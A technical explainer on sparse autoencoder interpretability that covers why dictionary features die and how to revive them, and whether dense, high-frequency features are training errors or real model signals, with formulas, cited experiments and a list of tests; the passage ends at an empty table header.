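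JumpReLU's separate thresholds may partly explain why it did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0. On the data with 50 true features, its L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. Such a plateau may reflect the data, so varying the penalty weight could help in choosing L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this plateau only on synthetic data, so a plateau on a real model would need to be compared with the elbow and with probing results.

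Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 for sparse probing varied considerably between layers of the same model. An L0 chosen for layer 12 is therefore only a starting point for layer 5 or 20, and a set of SAEs that covers every layer may need several sweeps.

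## Finding and explaining dead features

When L0 is low, fewer of an SAE's features fire per token on average, and some may never fire. Ordinary training can't easily revive them. The gradient for a feature's encoder weights, offset and decoder direction passes through its activation, so it is zero on every token where the feature doesn't fire. A feature that never fires therefore stops learning, however large the reconstruction error is.

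A dead feature can fire again only if something else changes. In the standard SAE, all features share the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input, and a shift in that bias can raise a dead feature's activation above zero. In a TopK SAE, a dead feature may also fire again when the features that outrank it become weaker.

A high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill features that were working. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on an image generator. The SAE started with no dead features, but about 80% died under the strongest L1 penalty.

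### Four reasons for a count of zero

A feature with no firings isn't necessarily dead. It may fire very rarely, the corpus may lack its concept, or a new threshold or a smaller $k$ may have stopped it from firing.

| Reason for the zero | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No input can activate the feature | Its offset is too negative for any input to outweigh | Calculate the highest value it could reach |
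| The feature is very rare | It fires on one token in 100 million | Count more tokens |
| The corpus lacks its concept | A feature for Korean, counted on Python code | Count on other text, including the SAE's training data |
| The rule for firing has changed | It usually ranks 50th, and $k$ has gone from 64 to 32 | Count again with the original rule |

The first test uses the feature's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU or TopK step. If every input vector has length 1, the pre-activation can't exceed

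$$\lVert w\rVert - w \cdot b_{\mathrm{pre}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

where $w$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ its offset. If this is negative, the feature is truly dead. If it is positive, the feature could still be dead in practice, because a language model produces only some of the possible vectors. A zero count then only limits the frequency, to about $3/N$ for $N$ independent tokens.

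Balagansky and colleagues found similar numbers of "almost dead" features, which fire less than once per 100,000 tokens, in the SAEs they compared at the training value of $k$ = 128. As they lowered $k$, the number grew much faster in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in their own HierarchicalTopK. The features that became almost dead had learned something, but their activations were rarely large enough to be kept at the smaller $k$.

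Very rare features are harder to judge. In *SynthSAEBench*, more features counted as dead when L0 was only 15, even with an extra loss to revive them, but many still fired occasionally. The benchmark's rarest true features have a base probability of 0.05%, or about 500 occurrences in a million samples. A learned feature that fires far less often probably matches no true feature, unless it represents one that can appear only with a rare parent. On real text, a feature that fires this rarely could be useful for representing a very rare concept.

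### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Bricken and colleagues found that many of their 2023 dictionaries contained a cluster of features that almost never fired. In one dictionary, the histogram of firing frequencies peaked near one token in 10 million and again near one in 100,000. By their informal judgment, almost none of the features in the rarer cluster were interpretable, while almost all the others were. With longer training, more of the rare features stopped firing entirely, so an earlier count of dead features would have missed many that were already useless.

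Neel Nanda repeated the experiment with 16,384 features in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. None were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 4% of features were dead and 7% were in the rare cluster.

Nearly all of Nanda's rare features had almost the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions differed. On one input, about 9,300 of the rare features (95%) fired together, even though the whole cluster adds less than 1 to mean L0. The same encoder direction appeared when Nanda trained another SAE from a different random start.

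Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers an explanation. Almost all of the rare features' encoder weight is on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the encoder subtracts its bias, these neurons provide nearly constant inputs, so weights on them can act as an extra negative offset. The L1 penalty makes useless features fire less, partly by changing those weights. Every feature receives the same constant inputs, so the useless features all turn in the same direction. On this account, the penalty suppressed them before they learned to represent anything useful.

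A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the rare features were still dying. A feature learns only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it gets rarer. But slow dying can't fully explain the cluster of rare features, because their frequencies would then keep falling. Nanda had seen them rise late in training, from below 1 in 100,000 to between 3 and 10 in 100,000.

### Activation outliers

Many features can be dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues used the same recipe to train TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Each SAE had 8,192 features and a $k$ of 64. The share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

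SAEs could be trained with no dead features on every language model tested, including GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT. For many protein and vision models, most features were dead even at the best learning rate. The type of data can't fully explain this difference, because the share of dead features also varied between layers of the same model. In the protein model ESM3, it was over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

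The layers with many dead features have a few dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature whose initial weight on the large dimension is 0.01 gets about +10 from it on every input, and a feature whose initial weight is −0.01 gets about −10. The other dimensions rarely add enough to change the sign, so the first feature almost always passes the ReLU and the second almost never does.

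More generally, if the biases start at zero, the pre-activation of feature $i$ has two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. The first part is a constant shift, and the second is a signal that depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension.

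A feature never rises above zero if its shift is more negative than the strongest signal in the sample can offset. For random starting weights and $N$ tokens, the share of such features is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. In a TopK SAE with $m$ features, a feature must also reach the top $k$, so the share that never fires is about

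$$\Phi\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right).$$

With 8,192 features and a $k$ of 64, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give these shares before training:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 34% | 97.7% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

At the limit, the same 64 features win on every input.

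The researchers tested this on synthetic data, where they could set $\gamma$ directly, and the share of dead features closely followed the formulas. They then measured 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for features that never rose above zero and 0.89 for features that never reached the top $k$. The correlations are for SAEs before training, so they don't establish how many features stay dead.

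The result also depends on how $\gamma$ is measured. The researchers first normalized each token's activation. Without this step, $\gamma$ was negatively correlated with feature death across the layers of one vision model, because differences in activation size between tokens hid the constant offset. The formula for features below zero also predicted too many deaths in some protein layers, where unusually strong signals occasionally keep a feature from dying.

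### Why training repairs so little

Training can revive features that start above zero but fall outside the top $k$. On synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 20, these features revived within about 200,000 steps, as the strongest features shrank. Features stuck below zero recovered only as the shared bias moved toward the mean, and they stayed dead when the researchers froze the bias.

The bias moves slowly toward the mean. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% of the distance with a $\gamma$ of 20, but only 50% to 70% with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of features were still dead.

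This happens because live features can learn to represent the mean faster than the bias can. When the input is large, a small change to an encoder weight has a larger effect than the same change to the bias. Once the live features reconstruct the mean, little error remains to change the bias.

The length of the mean vector matters as well as $\gamma$. The SAEs for AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both started with about 98% dead features, and $\gamma$ was about 15 in each case. But AlphaFold3's mean vector was 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, its SAE still had 98% dead features, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

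Starting the bias at the center of the activations removes the constant shift. This lowered the share of dead features before training from 83% to near zero in a middle layer of ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. The center used is the geometric median, because a few extreme tokens can distort the ordinary mean. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centering on the ordinary mean raised the share of dead features from 58% to 92%, while the geometric median reduced it to zero.

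Even with centering, 73% of features for the DNA model Evo1 were dead before training and about 58% were dead afterward. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components (the main directions of variation) hold 99% of the variance, so the features aligned with them usually activate instead of the others. Rescaling all the components to equal variance eliminated the dead features at the start of training, but the SAE then has to reconstruct minor directions as accurately as major ones.

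Outliers also can't account for all the dead features in very large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues already initialized the bias at the geometric median, yet without other remedies they found that up to 90% of features were dead in a 2-million-feature SAE for GPT-2. Almost none were dead in the much smaller GPT-2 dictionary that Simon and colleagues trained.

### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead features to a different geometric problem, which they call feature starvation. For any dictionary, the L1 penalty defines a best code for each activation, which the encoder must approximate in a single pass. If many features have similar directions, a small change in the activation can change the best code a lot. The encoder is too simple to reproduce these large changes, so it leaves some features below zero, where they get no gradient.

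They measure this sensitivity with a quantity that grows as

$$\frac{\lVert D_{\mathrm{off}}^{\top}D_{\mathrm{on}}\rVert}{\lambda_{\min}\left(D_{\mathrm{on}}^{\top}D_{\mathrm{on}}\right)}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{on}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{off}}$ contain the directions of the active and inactive features, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. For two active features with unit-length directions and a cosine similarity of $c$, this eigenvalue is $1-c$. Dividing by it multiplies the sensitivity by 100 if $c$ is 0.99 but leaves it unchanged if the directions are perpendicular.

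The squared penalty in their design limits this sensitivity. The design also sets each feature's L1 weight from its recent activity. In their formula, the weight falls as activity rises, although they write that very active features get a larger penalty, which makes room for underused ones. The squared penalty is a more likely reason for any improvement. One activation of 4 adds a penalty of 16, while two activations of 2 add only 8 in total, so the penalty favors spreading activation across similar features.

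| Data | Target L0 | Dead features, TopK | Dead features, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, very similar directions | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The new design usually had fewer dead features. It reconstructed the synthetic data slightly better than TopK did, but it reconstructed the activations of both language models worse. On Llama with a target L0 of 32, it explained 0.199 of the variance, compared with 0.505 for TopK. None of the SAEs used an auxiliary loss, so the TopK ones lacked their usual protection against dead features. For SAEs on the same Llama model, He and colleagues consider about 10% inactive features satisfactory.

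Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining dead features had too little training data. This explanation can apply only to features for rare concepts, because if all 131,072 features had fired equally often at an L0 of about 34, each would have fired about 100,000 times during training.

### Comparing the two explanations

Both explanations attribute dead features to geometry and predict that TopK will lose many features. Simon and colleagues point to a constant offset in the model's activations, present before training, while Chaudhry and colleagues point to similar directions in the dictionary, which make the encoder fail during training. Both explanations could be right, because Simon and colleagues accept that sparsity penalties and high learning rates also cause dead features.

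However, the synthetic test with similar directions can't separate the two, because Chaudhry and colleagues made the directions similar by giving them all the same component. If 16 active features each have strength 1, those components add up to a constant offset of length 16 × √0.9, or about 15. The rest of the activation varies by only about √(16 × 0.1), or 1.3, so the ratio $\gamma$ is about 12.

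For that $\gamma$, the formulas from Simon and colleagues predict that 96% of features would never fire in the TopK SAE and 36% would never rise above zero in a ReLU SAE like the new design. The reported figures were 97.7% and 40.9%. The close match may be partly luck, since the formulas ignore training and the strengths may have varied, but the constant offset could explain most of the result. Repeating the test after subtracting the mean would show how much of the result depends on similar directions alone.

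### Reviving dead features

Resampling is the most direct remedy for dead features. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for features that had not fired for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly, so the features would fire on them and start learning again. This increased the number of probably interpretable features and lowered the loss. Nanda reset features to random weights instead, which may partly explain the larger rare cluster.

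Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the error left by live ones:

1. Flag every feature that has not fired in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, $e = x-\hat{x}$.
3. Take the 512 flagged features with the highest pre-activations, and decode them into a prediction of the error, $\hat{e}$.
4. Add $\alpha\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$ to the training loss, with $\alpha$ typically set to 1/32.

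The extra loss increases compute by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. With both techniques, 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary were dead, leaving about 15 million live. An earlier Anthropic dictionary had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were live.

The auxiliary loss works less well when $k$ is small. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to revive their dead features, and some still had dead features when training ended. The loss also can't help a feature whose pre-activation is below zero on every input, because the ReLU blocks the gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the loss mainly kept additional features from falling below zero. In a middle layer of ESM3, the loss reduced the share of dead features from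 about 75% to 25%, while centering kept that share near zero.

A pre-activation penalty can reach features that are stuck below zero. If $a_i$ is a feature's pre-activation and $\theta_i$ is the threshold for firing, one simple form adds

$$\lambda_p\sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i-a_i)$$

to the loss. The gradient is the same whether $a_i$ is just below the threshold or far below it, so every silent feature gets a push upward. However, the push doesn't depend on whether the feature would reduce the reconstruction error. The weight $\lambda_p$ also has to be small, or too many features will fire.

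Another version penalizes differences between the features' mean pre-activations. Those differences come largely from the constant shifts that Simon and colleagues describe, so this penalty addresses the same problem as centering.

Anthropic tried "ghost grads", which send an artificial gradient to dead features. The method helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in its early tests on larger ones. A bug that treated every feature as dead at the start of training improved the results. The researchers wrote that they did not fully understand why the method helped.

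*Aligned Training* (2026) tries to prevent dead features by constraining how the SAE can change during training. It reports that almost none of the features are dead in 4,096-feature dictionaries for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs.

### What a low dead share proves

A low share of dead features shows only that most features fire. Nanda's SAE had no dead features, but the 60% of its features that fired rarely improved the language-modeling loss very little. Some of Simon and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs avoided dead features only by being less sparse. The ones for Evo1 and AlphaFold3 had no dead features, but their L0 was above 640 instead of the intended 64.

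Reviving features can still make a dictionary better. Simon and colleagues tested 187 biological concepts on ESM3 and counted how many had at least one feature that detected them well. In dictionaries of 8,192 features, centering raised the number from 73 to 127. But a centered dictionary of 2,048 features reached 100, so quadrupling the size added only 27 concepts. In a separate test of how similar each feature's top inputs were, only about 5,000 of the 8,192 features in a centered dictionary scored above zero.

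Some revived features may be near-copies of others. In the Pythia experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues with a target L0 of 32, the new design reduced the share of dead features from 13.9% to 1.3%, but the 90th percentile of their measure of similarity between directions rose from 0.33 to 0.63. They label higher values of this measure as better in their Pythia table but lower values as better in their Llama table. Several live features can also divide one concept between them, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Both possibilities are reasons to check whether revived features fire on the same tokens as older ones, and how much the reconstruction error rises when the revived features are removed.

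Dead features can also make other scores look better than they should. This probably happened in SAEBench, where ReLU SAEs first seemed to have little absorption. Karvonen and colleagues had trained those SAEs with the 2023 recipe from Bricken and colleagues. When the "starts with S" feature misses a word such as "short", the benchmark counts the miss as absorption only if another active feature supplies at least 40% of the first-letter signal. A dead feature for "short" can't do this because it never activates.

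## Deciding whether a dense feature is an error or a real signal

A dense feature fires on more than 10% of tokens, and it is often hard to see what those tokens have in common. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated dense features as a defect and changed the training loss to remove them. Sun and colleagues argued the same year that many dense features represent signals that are dense in the language model itself. If so, a dictionary without those features describes the model less accurately.

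### A penalty on firing frequency

Mean L0 is the sum of the features' firing frequencies. Smith and colleagues point out that an L0 penalty is therefore the same however that total is divided among the features. Training therefore keeps a dense feature if it lowers the reconstruction error.

They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If $p_j$ is the frequency of feature $j$ in a training batch, the penalty has the form

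$$\lambda\sum_j\left(p_j+\frac{p_j^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. Far below $p_0$, this is almost the ordinary L0 penalty. Far above it, the squared term dominates.

Suppose $p_0$ is 10%. A feature that fires on 0.39% of tokens then adds 4% more to the penalty than it would under L0 alone, while a feature that fires on 50% adds six times what it would under L0 alone. With $\lambda$ = 1, the penalty is 66.5 for the even dictionary described earlier and 215 for the uneven one, although both have the same mean L0.

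The researchers considered using the squared term alone. For a given mean frequency, this would minimize the variance of the frequencies, which would discourage very rare features as well as dense ones, a problem the linear term avoids.

They tested the penalty on JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense features and barely changed the rest of the frequency histogram. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared favorably with TopK.

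Interpretability scores averaged over all features showed no clear pattern. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fired, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones. Above a certain L0, their weighted scores also rose with L0, while those of the other designs fell, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

A better score could come from splitting a dense feature into several sparser ones. If ten features that each fire on 5% of tokens replace one that fires on 50%, their total contribution to L0 is still 0.5, but with $p_0$ at 10% the full penalty falls from 3.0 to 0.75. The loss therefore rewards splitting a dense feature whether or not the resulting features are meaningful. Smith and colleagues list this among their doubts about the method.

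In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense features might be the coordinates of a subspace the model always uses. If so, the reader argued, splitting them would make the dictionary less faithful to the model even if interpretability scores improved. The researchers agreed that this was plausible. One of them defended ad hoc training methods as long as the evaluation measures what people care about, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

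The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, and mentioned description length as a more principled basis for a sparsity loss. Under description length, a firing adds fewer bits the more common the feature is, which is the opposite of how the new penalty treats dense features. With $p_0$ at 10%, a small increase in frequency raises the new penalty almost three times as much for a feature that fires on 10% of tokens as for one that fires on 0.39%.

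In its next public release, Google DeepMind again penalized high frequencies. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, combine this penalty with one that pulls L0 toward a target. In the printed formula, the L0 penalty applies to each token, so together the penalties narrow both halves of the sparsity profile. With an aggressive frequency penalty, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of 50,000 sequences. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in the release was trained with a frequency penalty. The lack of dense features in these dictionaries is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals.

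### Why dense features come in opposed pairs

An SAE feature can't have a negative activation. To represent a quantity that is sometimes above its average and sometimes below it, an SAE needs two features that point in opposite directions. If $u$ is the signed value of the quantity and $d$ is its direction, then

$$u\,d=\max(u,0)\,d+\max(-u,0)\,(-d).$$

One feature fires when $u$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so each shows only half of the signal. For example, if $u$ measures how far a token is from the start of the text compared with the average, one feature fires late in the text and the other fires early.

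Sun and colleagues look for such pairs with an antipodality score. For feature $i$, with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, it is

$$s_i=\max_{j\ne i}\left[\cos(e_i,e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)\right].$$

If two features are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, so the signs of the cosines need checking. In the SAE where the researchers checked them, the score approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

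The score rose with firing frequency, and most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in three other SAEs, including TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), reports that the two features in a pair never fire on the same token.

### Merging a pair

We can merge an opposed pair into one coordinate that takes positive and negative values. If the two features fire on shares $p_+$ and $p_-$ of tokens, and both fire on a share $q$, the merged coordinate is active on

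$$p_++p_--q$$

of tokens, and mean L0 falls by $q$. For a pair that never fires together, $q$ is zero. Merging then adds the two frequencies and leaves the L0 of every token unchanged.

The uneven dictionary has 60 features that each fire on half of all tokens. Suppose they form 30 opposed pairs, with exactly one feature of each pair active on every token:

| | Pairs kept separate | Pairs merged |
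|---|---|---|
| Units in the dictionary | 16,384 | 16,354 |
| Dense units | 60 | 30 |
| Firing frequency of each dense unit | 50% | 100% |
| Mean L0 | 64 | 64 |
| Standard deviation of L0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Active units two random tokens share | 15.1 | 30.1 |

The standard deviation is 5.8, rather than the 7.0 it would be if the features fired independently, because each pair always contributes exactly one active feature. The number of shared units doubles because two tokens with opposite values of a coordinate now count as sharing it.

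Merging can also turn two ordinary features into a dense one. Suppose $u$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one feature fires only when $u > 1.5$ and the other only when $u < -1.5$. Each fires on 6.7% of tokens, so neither is dense, but the merged feature fires on 13.4%. A search for opposites should therefore include features somewhat below the 10% cutoff.

A report should give L0 and the frequencies before merging so that readers can compare them with other published SAEs. It can then add that 30 of the 64 features active on each token belong to signed coordinates that are always on. Only the other 34 change from token to token in the way people usually expect of a sparse code.

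### Retraining without the dense subspace

If dense features came only from the training method, an SAE would presumably learn them from any activations. Sun and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They set the part of every activation in the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features to zero, then trained a new SAE on the result. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features.

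For dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 features, removing the dense subspace left almost no dense features in the new SAE, while removing the ordinary subspace left many. Longer training did not remove dense features, and their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

The comparison matched the number of features but not necessarily the number of dimensions. If 100 dense features form 50 opposed pairs, they span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 ordinary features probably span close to 100. The control may therefore have removed more dimensions and still left the dense features in place, which strengthens the result. But the dense subspace probably contains much more of the activations' variance. A control that removed the same amount of variance from ordinary directions, even if it had to remove many more of them, could rule out variance as the explanation.

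The experiment shows that the cause of dense features lies in the model's activations, but not that the signal is useful to the model. A dense feature might also come from a dimension that is large on every token, like the activation outliers that can kill features. Removing that dimension would remove the feature. The researchers had to examine dense features individually to find out what they do.

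### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They gave each kind an automatic test:

| Kind | What the test measures | Cut-off | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, text position throughout |
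| Context | When steering changes which feature's examples a completion resembles, how often the change is in the intended direction | Above 75% | Middle layers |
| Entropy control | Share of the encoder direction that lies in 10 directions the output layer almost ignores | Above 20% | Last layers |
| Next-token letter | Share of the 100 tokens it raises or lowers most that start with the same character | At least 90% | Last layer |
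| Part of speech | How well nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as one group, predict its firing (AUC) | Above 0.75 | Early layers |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity with the main direction of variation | Above 0.75 | Many layers |

To test whether features track position, the researchers correlated distance with the activation's projection onto each feature's decoder direction, using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They used the projection because the feature's own activation is zero below its threshold, which hides part of the signal. The paragraph features did not respond to extra line breaks that only changed the formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. It makes sense for a position signal to be dense, since predicting a period requires information about how much of the sentence has passed. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks,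 so a feature that passes the test may also represent other things.

The **entropy** features depend on how the model makes its final prediction. The model divides the last activation by its overall size, and the unembedding matrix then turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Some directions have almost no direct effect on those scores, but a large component in one of them increases the activation's size, so the division shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%.

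A random direction in Gemma 2 2B has about 7% of its length in the 10 ignored directions. In layer 25, 75% of the features above the 20% cut-off were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense features. The combined activation of one pair of opposed features correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing that pair's direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the final division fixed, as the mechanism predicts. Some other features in this group had a negligible effect, so being above the cut-off doesn't establish that a feature controls entropy.

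The **context** features are the most surprising because their meaning appears to change from one text to another. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. To test whether the pair affects what the model writes, the researchers removed its direction at the last token, added back one of the two features at twice its earlier strength in that text, and let the model continue. A second language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled.

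Steering gives the stronger evidence that the direction matters. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in judgment went in the intended direction, compared with about half expected by chance. There is weaker evidence that a feature's meaning changes between texts. For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. This difference is weak evidence because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble examples about anything else, whatever the feature represents. The researchers accept that the features could instead have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

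Letter features predict the first letter of the next token. Layer 25 has 114 of them. Only 21 are dense, but these make up 20% of the layer's dense features, which implies a total of about 105 dense features, or 0.6% of the dictionary. A feature for the letter R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. A more specific feature for "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens. The 10% threshold for density therefore separates features that have much the same function.

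To test whether part of speech predicts when a feature fires, the researchers used about 200,000 tokens from a corpus with grammatical labels. Membership in a broad group of words predicted the firing of many early-layer features with an AUC of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. For a yes/no predictor like this, the AUC is the average of the share of firings that fall on words in the group and the share of non-firing tokens that fall outside it. The researchers chose the broad group after narrower categories had predicted firing poorly, so the result would be worth testing on other text.

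One pair of opposed features usually reconstructs most of the first principal component. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, 2025) linked dense features more generally to the main directions of variance. The later study supports a much narrower link, because its other dense features had little of their length even in the top five components. Changing L0 or the dictionary size neither eliminated the aligned features nor added many. Their meaning is mostly unclear, so this test identifies a feature's direction but not its function.

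More than half of the dense features remain unexplained. The classification also covers only one model, and most of the analysis uses one dictionary size and one sparsity level. The classification gives good reason not to delete dense features automatically, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular one is meaningful.

### Changes from layer to layer

The likely explanation for a dense feature depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense features is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers as the letter and entropy features appear. In layers 0 to 4, the share of features above a 5% or 10% cut-off fluctuates, mostly because of part-of-speech features close to those cut-offs. The fluctuations disappear with a 20% cut-off, so they probably reflect small differences in training.

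Sun and colleagues also took the features in each layer that fire on more than 20% of tokens and measured the angles between the subspaces these features span in different layers. An angle near 0° means two subspaces largely overlap, and one near 90° means they barely overlap. Layers 0 to 4 largely shared one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 shared another, and the last few layers differed from both. Subspaces spanned by 100 random ordinary features were close to 90° apart for every pair of layers, so the overlap is specific to dense features.

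Dense features also appear in transcoders, dictionaries that predict the output of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing an activation. In an April 2025 note, Anthropic described the 10 densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six, including features for content words, newlines and commas. They had expected such a large dictionary to split dense features into rarer ones. Because these ten remained, they suspected that all ten have an interpretable role. They interpreted the features by inspection and did not run intervention tests like those of Sun and colleagues.

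None of the ten dense features had an opposite. The two with the most complementary meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. A transcoder feature describes a step in a computation, and two opposite conditions needn't have opposite effects, so the lack of an opposite is weak evidence about whether a transcoder feature is an error or a real signal.

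### A stable subspace with unstable features

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same dense subspace but different dense features within it. The sparsity rule could explain this.

Suppose a model represents two signals in perpendicular directions, and an SAE uses two directions rotated by 45° instead. If both signals are present on every token, either choice needs two active coordinates, so L0 doesn't distinguish them. If each signal is present on 1% of tokens and they never occur together, the correct directions add 0.02 to mean L0, while the rotated ones add 0.04 because each signal activates both coordinates. Sparsity pressure can therefore identify the directions of rare signals but not those of signals that are always present.

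A dense feature may mix two real signals, such as sentence position and paragraph position, and then neither label fits it exactly. Sun and colleagues mention this as a limit of their classification. The subspace spanned by such features can be faithful to the model even when no single feature in it is monosemantic.

Ordinary features can be unstable in the same way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs across random starts, models, layers and dictionary sizes. Features that recurred carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while those that did not recur mattered little and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But the unstable features were concentrated in subspaces that recurred, so a feature's failure to recur does not by itself show that it is noise.

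A dense feature could also be a blend of sparse ones. If a feature responds to 100 unrelated concepts that each occur independently on 0.3% of tokens, it fires on about 26% of tokens even though none of the concepts is dense. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the dense features they couldn't explain are blends like this, and they regard telling them from real dense signals as an open problem.

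### Testing one dense feature

The tests below start with the cheapest. Their results count for more in combination than separately.

1. **Look for its opposite.** Compute the antipodality score against every other feature, including those below the 10% line. Check that both cosines are negative and that the two features never fire together. If so, analyze them as one signed coordinate.
2. **Correlate it with known quantities.** Project the activations onto the feature's decoder direction. Compare the result with the token's position in the sentence, paragraph and text, and with the entropy of the model's next prediction. Also check part of speech and the tokens that the direction raises or lowers most. Confirm any match on separate documents, because with this many comparisons some will look good by chance.
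3. **Remove its direction.** Replace the coordinate with a constant, such as its average, and measure the change in the model's loss and entropy. If entropy changes, repeat the test with the final division held fixed.
4. **Compare training seeds.** Train a second SAE from a different random start. Find the feature's closest match there, and then measure how much of its direction lies in the second SAE's dense subspace.
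5. **Retrain without its subspace.** Remove the direction, or the whole dense subspace, from the activations and train again. Do the same with ordinary directions that contain a similar amount of variance.

The choice of control matters most in experiments that remove a direction. Sun and colleagues compared their entropy features with 50 features chosen at random. About 0.6% of the dictionary was dense, so such a sample would usually contain no dense features. Removing any high-variance direction might change the output more than removing a rare feature's direction. Other dense features with similar variance would make a fairer comparison.

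For the comparison of seeds, let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the second SAE's dense subspace. If $d$ is the feature's decoder direction with unit length, the share of its squared length inside that subspace is

$$\lVert Q^{\top}d\rVert^2.$$

If the subspace has 50 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would score about 2%. If a feature scored 95% but its closest single match had a cosine similarity of only 0.6, that would suggest the subspace is real but its axes are arbitrary, and the analysis should treat the subspace as a unit. The extra seeds in *Gemma Scope 2* can't be used for this test because the frequency penalty removed the dense features.

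Retraining the SAE on data with the feature's direction removed takes the most compute. If the new SAE learns other dense features in place of the original, that suggests the training method favors dense features. The original feature's disappearance proves nothing, because it can't return along a direction that is no longer in the data. Replacements are hard to spot when only one feature's direction is removed, because the other dense features remain, so it is better to remove the whole dense subspace.

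| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
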